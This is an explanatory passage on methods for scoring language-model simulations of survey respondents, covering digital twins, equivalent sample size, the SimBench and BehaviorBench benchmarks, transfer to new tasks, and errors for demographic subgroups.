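It also matters whether a correlation is calculated across questions or across people. Park and colleagues reported a correlation much higher than 0.2, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Suppose a model predicts 6, 2 and 5 on three questions for everybody, because most people like honesty, dislike theft and are fairly fond of holidays. A person who answers 7, 1 and 5 has a correlation of more than 0.99 with the model, although the model has no information about her. Across people, the model's prediction for each question never varies, so it has no correlation with their answers. Social scientists usually want to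 know who is more likely to vote or to buy, so they need the correlation across people.

### Good predictions and realistic samples

The spread of the answers also matters, because a pollster uses the whole sample rather than one twin at a time. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%). Simulated people being too alike is a familiar problem, and long personas did not solve it.

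But a good forecaster with little information should also produce a narrow spread. If the best available information has a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, the most accurate predictions have a spread only 20% as wide as the real one. If the researcher widens the predictions until their spread matches people's and keeps the correlation at 0.2, the average error rises from 0.78 to 1.01 standard deviations of people's answers, an increase of nearly 30%. Predictions can't be both as accurate as possible for individuals and as varied as people's real answers unless the model knows people very well.

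*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports the same conflict in a test on 340 people who had taken the General Social Survey. It recommends checking agreement with individuals and the distribution of answers separately, both against real respondents.

The conflict also affects how to read another result of the twin study. On average, the twins' answers differed from the empty persona's by 17.5% of the scale and from those of the people they represented by 25.2%. Peng and colleagues propose testing whether future twins are closer to the person than to the empty persona. This is a sensible requirement for a stand-in, but a cautious forecaster would fail it, because when information about a person is weak, the most accurate prediction for them is close to the prediction for people in general.

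A simulated sample can have the right distribution of answers to every question and still be wrong about how opinions go together. If half of the population supports a carbon tax, half supports a wealth tax, and 90% either support both or oppose both, then 45% support both. A simulation in which half of the personas support each tax, independently of the other, matches the percentage for each tax, but only 25% of its personas support both. A researcher who used it to study political coalitions would find no coalitions. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), most tests score simulated answers one question at a time, either person by person or as a distribution, so they would not detect this error.

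The score can also distort comparisons between groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The score itself may explain some of the political difference, because people with moderate views probably choose the middle of political scales more often, and a random guess is on average closer to a middle answer than to an extreme one. To separate this effect from a real difference in how well the twins predict each group, one would calculate a random or demographic baseline for each group and compare the twins' gains over it.

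### Averages and effects

Peng and colleagues also measured the gap between the average twin and the average person on each outcome. The gaps averaged 0.352 of the people's standard deviation. Researchers often describe gaps of this size reassuringly. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) simulated 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey with two methods and found gaps of 0.37 and 0.40. It notes that such estimates would conventionally be called moderately similar. However, the simulated respondents' patterns of answers overlapped with those of the matching real people only about 40% of the time.

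A gap in standard deviations is easier to judge when converted into a number of people. If s is the standard deviation of people's answers, the average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of s²/n. The twins' average gap was 0.352s, which squares to about 0.124s², so the two errors are equal when n is about 8. Peng and colleagues round this to 10. If anything, 8 is generous to the twins, because squaring an average gap understates the average of the squared gaps. For estimating what a population thinks on a typical question in these studies, hundreds of digital twins were about as good as the average of eight randomly chosen people.

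Averages over many questions also hide some large errors. One question in the first project described a flu that kills 10% of those who fall ill and a vaccine that kills 5%, and asked whether people would take the vaccine. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. Another experiment tested whether mentioning a number beforehand sways people's guesses of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. It did sway people, and only about one in ten gave the right answer, 54. Almost 99% of the twins answered correctly, so the number could have little effect on them.

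Another common score is the number of known effects the twins reproduce, which depends on what counts as a success. Ten of the between-group experiments gave the usual result in people. The preprint counts six of these as reproduced by the twins, and the journal version counts five. The two versions differ on an experiment with three questions, in which people showed the effect on all three and the twins showed it on one.

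The score also depends on how well known the experiments are. In the new studies, twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic version of the experiment. In an unpublished version, people showed the effect but the twins did not. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training text contained the classic result. In this case, a score based on textbook experiments would have overstated how well the twins match people, and adjusting the baseline or ceiling could not correct it.

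### Counting a model's worth in people

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, turn the conversion into people into a general measure, the equivalent sample size. It is the smallest number of real cases on which a chosen algorithm must train in order to predict new cases at least as well as the language model does. If e(N) is the algorithm's expected error after training on N people, then

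equivalent sample size = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ the language model's error

Erev and colleagues proposed a similar measure for theories of choice, the equivalent number of observations, but it compares a theory with the plain average of people's answers. An algorithm can use details such as each person's age and job, so it is harder to beat.

To find e(N) for N = 100 in a survey of 3,000 people, researchers would divide the respondents into 30 blocks of 100. They would train the algorithm on the first block, use it to predict the other 2,900 people's answers and record the error, then repeat this with each block and average the 30 errors. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, this method trains on the small part of the data, because the aim is to learn how well the algorithm does when data are scarce. Doing the same for other block sizes gives an error curve that falls as N grows, and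 the equivalent sample size is the N at which the curve reaches the language model's error.

Both errors are uncertain, so Gao and colleagues also calculate a 95% confidence lower bound on the equivalent sample size. Starting with the smallest N, they test whether the algorithm's error is significantly higher than the language model's, and the bound is the first N where it isn't.

This test used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. GPT-4 received a persona with facts such as age, job, education, state, health and religion, and predicted one further fact about the person. The data came out in October 2024, after the model's training cut-off in April 2023. The comparison models were a random forest and a regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small.

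| Fact to predict | GPT-4's error | At least this many people, against the regression | Against the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents a home | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root-mean-square error) | 20 | 17 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 made slightly fewer errors about smoking than about home ownership, yet its answers were worth those of at least 590 people on home ownership and possibly nobody on smoking. Raw error rates are misleading here because smoking is uncommon. Suppose one adult in eight smokes. Predicting that nobody smokes would then be wrong 12.5% of the time, and copying one randomly chosen person's answer for everybody would be wrong on average 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or 22%, of the time. An error rate of 23% is therefore poor for smoking but good for home ownership, where the two answers are much more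 evenly balanced.

Any report of an equivalent sample size has to name the competing algorithm, because someone could make a simulator look valuable by choosing a bad one. Gao and colleagues point out that the equivalent sample size could be infinite if the algorithm is too rigid ever to catch up, and they recommend using algorithms that suit the problem. The results are also only for GPT-4 with one prompt, and a newer model might do better on wages or worse on drinking.

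The preprint of the twin study includes a similar comparison on the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, or about 225 when both XGBoost and the twins had only demographic facts. It needed only about 75 people to match the twins' individual-level accuracy.

The same digital twins are as useful as data from about 180 people for ranking individuals, 75 for predicting each individual's answer, and 8 for estimating the average. The numbers differ because ranking people requires a model that relates hundreds of traits to an answer, which takes a lot of data to learn, whereas a handful of people is enough for a rough average.

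Human judgement is another simple baseline. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The treatment's actual effect on people fell within the forecasts' margin of error in all five cases, but its effect on the twins fell outside it in three. The forecasters anticipated people's behaviour better than the twins', which is a problem for a company that hopes experienced staff will notice when its simulation goes wrong.

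### The human answers are measurements too

Every score so far treats the human answers as correct, but they are estimates from particular people recruited in a particular way, so a simulator can lose points for not matching errors in those estimates.

The size of the human error depends on what one is measuring. In Twin-2K-500, people's answers to the held-back questions were only about 82% consistent, but the averages hardly moved because individual changes of mind cancelled out. The share refusing the vaccine, for example, was 45.1% the first time and 44.8% the second. Both figures came from the same people. Two separate random samples of 2,058 people could easily differ by up to 3 points on such a question by chance, and two samples of 200 could differ by almost 10.

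Samples from different sources can differ by much more than chance would explain, as Stevenson's comparison of pollsters in the 2026 Senate races suggested. Most research on digital twins has no election result to show which sample is more accurate, and usually has only one panel. Toubia and colleagues chose their participants to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity but not by politics. Their final sample had 345 people who called themselves very liberal and 137 who called themselves very conservative, which probably isn't the national balance. On a political question, a simulator that described the whole country perfectly would score worse against this panel than one that shared the panel's political lean.

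People who stay in a study can also differ from those who leave. The 340 respondents in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* came from a follow-up survey that kept only 38% of its intended participants.

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr measured how consistent human answers were by running the same questionnaire about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with a human sample from Prolific in each. They also generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They checked 123 variables for agreement between the waves and between simulated and real people. Their research centre's blog summarises the study in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026).

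| | Agreement between repeated waves |
|---|---|
| Whole simulated sample from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Simulated respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The human row gives a ceiling, which most studies lack. Even a second sample of people, recruited from the same website a week or two later, failed to reproduce 13% of the checks, so a simulation should not be expected to agree with a human sample more often than another human sample does.

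With the best of the three methods, the simulated samples were as repeatable as the human ones. Their agreement with people was still below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement far less than repeatability. So a company that runs a simulation twice and gets the same result has learned very little about whether the result is true.

A simulated persona's answers can be too repeatable. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) proposes comparing a persona's stability with the range found when people answer twice, so that a persona whose answers change less than people's do also fails. People's answers also shift with the wording and order of questions, so a simulation that ignored such changes would be no use for choosing between two wordings of a question. Language models' answers can also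 vary between identical runs, so one run is only a single sample. Peng and colleagues' main results differ from their best ones partly because of a single setting for randomness.

### What a report of a test should state

Most of these problems would be visible to readers if researchers and companies published a few more facts with each score:

- The formula for the score, what they averaged it over, and whether they chose it before seeing the results. Peng and colleagues registered the correlation in advance but not the accuracy or the baselines, and say so.
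- The raw score next to the scores of random answers, one fixed answer for everybody and a persona with demographic facts only. If there are enough human answers to the same questions, the score of an algorithm trained on them belongs there too.
- Where the human ceiling comes from: which people, which questions, and how long they waited before answering again.
- At least one score for individuals and one for the distribution of answers. For a simulation that somebody will use to study how opinions are related, also a comparison of those relationships.
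- How far a second human sample, preferably from another supplier, differed from the first on the same questions.
- The results for each main group of people, each with its own baseline.
- The exact model, prompt, settings and number of runs, along with who supplied the simulator and who paid for the test.

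## Whether success on a benchmark carries over to new questions and people

People who read that a simulator did well on a benchmark usually want to use it for something the benchmark left out, such as a question about a new law or a survey of dairy farmers. They need to know how well it transfers, meaning how accurate it is on questions, people or settings of a different kind from those it was built on. Simulators get modest overall scores on the shared benchmarks that researchers have built for simulated behaviour since 2025, and their scores vary so much between tasks and groups that the overall score is a poor guide to any particular task or group.

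### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets, including moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys from several continents. Every question is multiple choice, in English, and can be answered on its own. The language model receives a description of a group, such as American workers on the website Mechanical Turk, and estimates what share of them would choose each option. In 7,167 cases, the group is the whole sample of a dataset. The other 6,343 cases concern groups defined by one characteristic, such as being 30 to 49 years old. The researchers drew these cases from five large surveys, choosing questions on which groups differ.

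The score for each question is

score = 100 × (1 − Σ|P − Q| / Σ|P − U|)

P is the share of people who chose an option, Q is the model's estimate of that share, U is the share the option would get if all were equally popular, and the sums run over the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

Suppose 70% of people choose option A, 20% choose B and 10% choose C, and a model predicts 90%, 5% and 5%. Its errors are 20, 15 and 5 points, which total 40. A uniform guess of 33.3% for each option has errors of 36.7, 13.3 and 23.3 points, which total 73.3. The model's score is 100 × (1 − 40/73.3), or 45.5.

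Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with 40.8, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 34.6. Most of the models scored below 20, and nine scored below 0. A score of 40.8 means that the model's error was on average about 59% of a uniform guess's. The formula measures how far the model and the uniform guess each are from the human answers, but not how far they are from each other, so the score does not establish the paper's claim that the model's predictions were closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one.

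| | A | B | C | Score | Total distance from the uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100 | 73.3 |
| Model that exaggerates agreement | 90% | 5% | 5% | 45.5 | 113.3 |
| Model that understates agreement | 50% | 27% | 23% | 45.5 | 33.3 |

Both models are 40 points from the human answers, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The one that understates agreement is a little closer to the uniform guess than to the human answers, while the one that exaggerates agreement is nearly three times as far from the guess as from the human answers. The difference would matter to a pollster, because the first model would make a popular policy look contested and the second would make a contested one look settled.

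The formula also penalises errors more heavily on questions where people are more evenly divided. If people split 40/30/30 and a model predicts 50/25/25, its total error is 20 points, but a uniform guess has an error of only 13.3, so the model scores −50. If people split 90/5/5 and a model predicts 70/15/15, its total error is twice as large, yet it scores 65. An average over both kinds of question therefore depends heavily on how many of each the benchmark contains.

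This matters for one of the paper's main findings. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them on questions where they don't. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that tuned models are better at doing what the prompt asks but put too much probability on one answer.

Larger models scored higher in every family that Hu and colleagues could compare, and scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Letting models reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that making models larger may well produce highly accurate simulators. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so a benchmark with newer models would give better evidence of whether this is happening.

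### BehaviorBench

In *BEHAVIORBENCH*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6, on 12 tasks. In half of the tasks, the model predicts behaviour, either moves in economic games or answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire. In three more, it infers something about a person, such as her age from her personality scores. The remaining three tasks are to play a number-guessing game to win, to answer questions from an economics contest, and to fill in parts of the research workflow behind published papers.

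The newer models are clearly better at economics but only sometimes better at predicting people. GPT 5.6 Sol answered 94.8% of the contest questions correctly, against 78.4% for GPT-4.1. Given a person's demographics, it predicted their answer to a questionnaire item 32.4% of the time, against 29.2% for GPT-4.1. But when predicting a player's next move from the earlier rounds of a game, it missed by an average of 22.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100, against 18.1 for GPT-4.1. The correlation with MMLU-Pro in SimBench came from models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, but among the strongest models, greater knowledge seems to be a poor guide to how well a model simulates people.

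Huang and colleagues ranked models separately on predicting individuals and on matching the distribution of people's answers or traits. They scored each model by its mean win rate, which is the share of other models it beats on a task, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Rank for individuals | Rank for distributions | Spread of answers (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
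| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

Models can rank differently on accuracy than on how closely their answers match the human distribution. This is because, when a model has little information about people, its most accurate predictions for individuals vary less than their real answers. In predicting answers from demographics, GPT 5.6 Sol was right most often (32.4% of the time), but its Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.88. Centaur was right 24.7% of the time but had the smallest distance, 0.43.

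Centaur ranks low for individuals partly because it did poorly on the number-guessing game, the economics contest and the research workflows. These are three of the eleven tasks with an individual-level score, but they don't involve predicting anyone. A pollster choosing a simulator has no reason to care about them, so she should read the results for each task rather than the ranking.

A win rate also doesn't show how far even the best model is from people. To estimate the smallest distance a model could be expected to reach, Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the human answers and measured how much the samples differed by chance. Averaged over nine tasks, the best model's distance was 4.6 times this minimum, but the ratio varied widely between tasks.

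| What the model predicts | Best distance of any model | Minimum from resampling people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire item, from all the person's other answers | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Questionnaire item, from the person's earlier answers | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Questionnaire item, from demographics | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| Next move in a game, from earlier rounds | 6.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| First move in a game | 16.3 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
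| First move in a game, from the person's moves in other games | 10.3 | 1.1 | 9.4 |

For the three tasks of inferring a person's traits, the ratio is between 4.0 and 5.5. The best models therefore come fairly close to the distribution of answers on a famous personality questionnaire but remain far from the distribution of moves in economic games. A company that relied on the average of 4.6 would underestimate the models on the questionnaire and overestimate them in the games. It also could not choose a single best model, because a different model has the best distance in each of these six rows.

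The last row of the table is a test of transfer, because the model has to use what a person did in some games to predict what she will do in a different one. The best model's predictions of individual moves were off by 24.8 points on average. If people's moves were spread evenly from 0 to 100, predicting 50 for everyone would be off by 25 on average. The real moves are probably not spread so evenly, but the result makes it unlikely that the models had learned much about a player's character from her other games.

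### Models built on one kind of data and tested on another

Researchers who train a model on behavioural data want to know whether it has learned something general about people or only patterns specific to one dataset. The economists Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and their colleagues studied this with data on the sure payments people will accept in place of gambles. They treated each group of participants, with the gambles it faced, as a separate domain. Flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted better than standard economic models such as prospect theory when trained and tested on the same domain, but the economic models did better when trained on some domains and tested on others.

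Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this reversal, since the algorithms had already predicted held-out data from the same domain better than the simple theories did. They had learned real patterns, but ones specific to that domain. An algorithm may learn, for example, that students in one laboratory round their answers to multiples of five, which helps it predict other students there but misleads it about participants elsewhere. A model with only a few parameters can't learn this habit. This is a reason to test on whole new domains and to keep simple theories in the comparison, because a benchmark that splits each dataset at random will favour more flexible models.

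Language models are more flexible than any of these algorithms, but their training text is much broader than one laboratory's data, so the result may not apply to them directly. Manning and Horton tested whether agents based on a language model could predict how people play new games. They wrote instructions based on theories of how people reason in games, and used human data from a few "seed" games to choose how to apply them. They defined a population of 883,320 new games, related to the seed games in concept but different in structure, and drew 1,500 at random. In preregistered experiments, the agents predicted people's first moves better on average than both game-theoretic equilibrium and the same language model without the instructions.

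The comparison with the unmodified model is more useful than the one with equilibrium, because it shows that what the agents gained from the seed games carried over to games with a different structure. Equilibrium is easier to beat because it assumes that every player correctly anticipates what the others will do, and people facing a game for the first time often don't. The average result should hold for the other 881,820 games, since the 1,500 tested were a random sample, but the agents may still have done worse than equilibrium in many individual games.

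SubPOP is the closest equivalent for surveys. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on how American demographic groups had answered thousands of opinion questions, then tested them on a survey they had not trained on. Fine-tuning reduced the distance between the simulated and human distributions of answers by up to 46%. The models improved on new questions, although the two American opinion surveys are similar in subject and style.

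Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models called Socrates on SocSci210, a collection of experiments, and this improved the models' predictions for new studies. BehaviorBench is a harder test of these models because its games and personality questionnaire are less similar to their training data. A random guess on the questionnaire is right 20% of the time.

| Share of questionnaire answers predicted correctly | From demographics | From earlier answers | From all other answers |
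|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates (Llama, trained to imitate recorded answers) | 24.0% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Socrates (Qwen, trained to prefer recorded answers to other answers) | 23.9% | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| Centaur | 24.7% | 33.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, no behavioural training | 28.4% | 37.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 40.6% | 49.0% |

The Llama version of Socrates gained nothing from being given a person's other answers. Its training examples described people mainly by demographic facts, so it probably never learned to use such answers. It also scored 0% on the economics contest, which is worse than guessing, most likely because it had stopped giving answers in the required form. Yet of all 20 models, it came closest to the distribution of people's first moves in games. Some of what it learned about how varied people are seems to have carried over, but its ability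 to tell one person from another did not.

These comparisons can't show how much fine-tuning helped or hurt Socrates, because BehaviorBench did not include the models from which it was made. Those models were also much smaller than the leading ones, with 8 or 14 billion parameters. Centaur can be roughly compared with Llama 3.3, because its developers started from an earlier version of that model. Centaur predicted moves within a game better than Llama 3.3 and questionnaire answers worse, as one would expect of a model trained on psychology experiments.

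Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 649,394 records, which improved the models' distribution scores by 46% to 63% and their individual scores by 4% to 12%. The records did not overlap with the test, but they came from the same three sources and covered nearly the same tasks. The result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning helps on new cases of familiar tasks, but it is weaker evidence about new tasks than the Socrates and Centaur results are.

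### Exaggerated and missing differences between groups

Companies often want simulated samples so they can break results down by age, income or race, since small groups are expensive to survey. Benchmarks suggest that simulation is weakest for these breakdowns. In SimBench, models had particular trouble simulating specific groups, most of all religious and ideological ones.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality American and Canadian surveys on seven subjects, including health, crime and politics. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

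A model can predict a group's answers less accurately than the survey's overall average does and still have a respectable benchmark score. Suppose a survey's answers split 55/32/13 overall and 60/30/10 among retired people, and a model predicts 70/20/10 for the retired. On SimBench's formula the model scores 62.5, well above the best average score in that benchmark, but using the survey's overall split as the prediction would score 81. The model still scores well because the formula measures improvement over a uniform guess, which is much less accurate than the overall split. The comparison with the overall split therefore matters to anyone who already has a survey's overall results and is considering simulating the breakdown by group.

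The Pew Research Center's test in September 2026 used digital twins. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans, although many people had hoped simulation would be most useful for hard-to-reach groups. In an early test by Morris and colleagues, errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. One plausible reason is that a model trained on little text about Black Republicans gives answers typical of Black Americans or of Republicans, and these two groups hold opposing views on many political questions.

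The direction of the error varies between tests. Pew found that simulation exaggerated the differences between groups, while the simulated voters in Verasight's Senate forecasts differed too little. Ratto found both errors in one study. The models erased group differences in people's reports of whether they could get services and in other aspects of lived experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions.

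A single fault could produce both errors. A model might predict roughly how each group leans but make every group more unanimous than it is. For example, if the true share of a group that supports something is p, the model might predict p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). A group that is 55% in favour would then be predicted to be about 60% in favour, and a group that is 90% in favour would be predicted to be about 99% in favour.

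| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive question, people | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Divisive question, simulation | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Question on which most agree, people | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Question on which most agree, simulation | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

The same distortion doubles the difference between groups when they lean in opposite directions and halves it when they lean the same way. If the model gave every persona its group's most common answer, the difference would be 100 points on the divisive question and zero on the other. This fits Smith's report of both exaggerated group differences and opinions that look almost universal. The distortion would also explain why models erase differences in access to services, if most people in every group say they have access. We would expect instruction tuning to produce it, given SimBench's evidence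 that tuned models concentrate too much on one answer.

How researchers collect the answers probably matters too. Verasight's model estimated the probability of each vote instead of choosing one, and cautious probability estimates tend to stay close to the average. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same model the same questions both ways. If it is right, the differences between groups should be larger when each persona has to choose one answer, at least on divisive questions.

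Too much unanimity can't explain all of the models' errors. Ratto also found that models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. If the models had understood each group's views and only overstated the agreement within it, they would have kept the groups in the right order, so in these cases they must have been wrong about the views themselves. A researcher could correct for a consistent distortion, but for errors like these she needs answers from the groups concerned.

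### From an average score to one new use

Knowing a model's average benchmark score precisely does little to help predict its score on a new dataset. Suppose a market researcher wants to know how a model will do on her own survey, and the model averages 40 over 20 datasets, with scores that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 25. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 28 to 52, while the 95% prediction interval for one more dataset runs from about −14 to 94. Adding datasets to the benchmark would narrow the first interval towards a point, but the second would never get much narrower than plus or minus 49.

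She can make a prediction without assuming that scores follow a bell curve if her survey is like one more random draw from the population that supplied the 20 datasets. Her survey's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 21 scores. There is a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, that the model will do worse on her survey than on any of the 20 datasets, and a 17 in 21 chance, about 81%, that its score will fall between the second lowest and second highest of the 20 existing scores. Andrews and colleagues use similar reasoning to forecast how well economic models will do in a new domain. The ranges are wide, but they accurately reflect what the benchmark has shown. A user can only work them out if the organisers publish the score for each dataset.

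Even this modest forecast holds only if the new use resembles a random draw, which it seldom does. For SimBench, Hu and colleagues chose datasets with many participants, self-contained questions and licences that allow republication. People turn to simulation when they can't find many participants, or when nobody has published anything on the subject. They may also want to simulate a conversation or a series of decisions, which SimBench leaves out. These differences are more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it.

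A large difference in average benchmark score justifies choosing one model over another for a first trial, but not trusting its simulated answers to a particular question. Results on tasks close to the intended use are better evidence, if the user keeps the model and prompt from the test. Kennedy and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts in a persona could move overall estimates of public opinion by ten points or more, so a benchmark score for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one.

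Organisers could provide stronger evidence by holding out whole datasets. They would choose the prompt, or fine-tune the model, on 19 of the 20 datasets, score it on the one left out, and repeat this until each dataset had been left out once. The 20 scores would show how well the whole procedure works on data that had no influence on it, which is how someone with a new survey would use it. These scores would tend to be lower than those from random splits, and the size of the drop would show how much of the usual score comes from familiarity with the dataset.

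The user can also test the simulation herself. Checking one simulated percentage to within 4 points takes about 600 randomly chosen people, and their answers make the simulation unnecessary for that question, so the check is worthwhile only if it also tells her about other questions. If she has 500 questions, she could put a random 30 of them to 600 people and compare the results with the simulation. Because the 30 were drawn at random, their average error is a fair estimate for the other 470, as in Manning and Horton's design. If the simulation missed one of the 30 by more than 15 points, she should expect misses of that size on around 16 of the remaining questions, though with a sample this small the true number could be as high as 80.

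Her check would cover only the population as a whole. A random sample of 600 American adults would probably include fewer than a dozen Black Republicans, and a percentage based on ten people can easily be wrong by 30 points, as much as the worst simulated subgroups were in Verasight's early test. To find out whether the simulation works for Black Republicans, she would have to recruit several hundred of them and ask them the same 30 questions.
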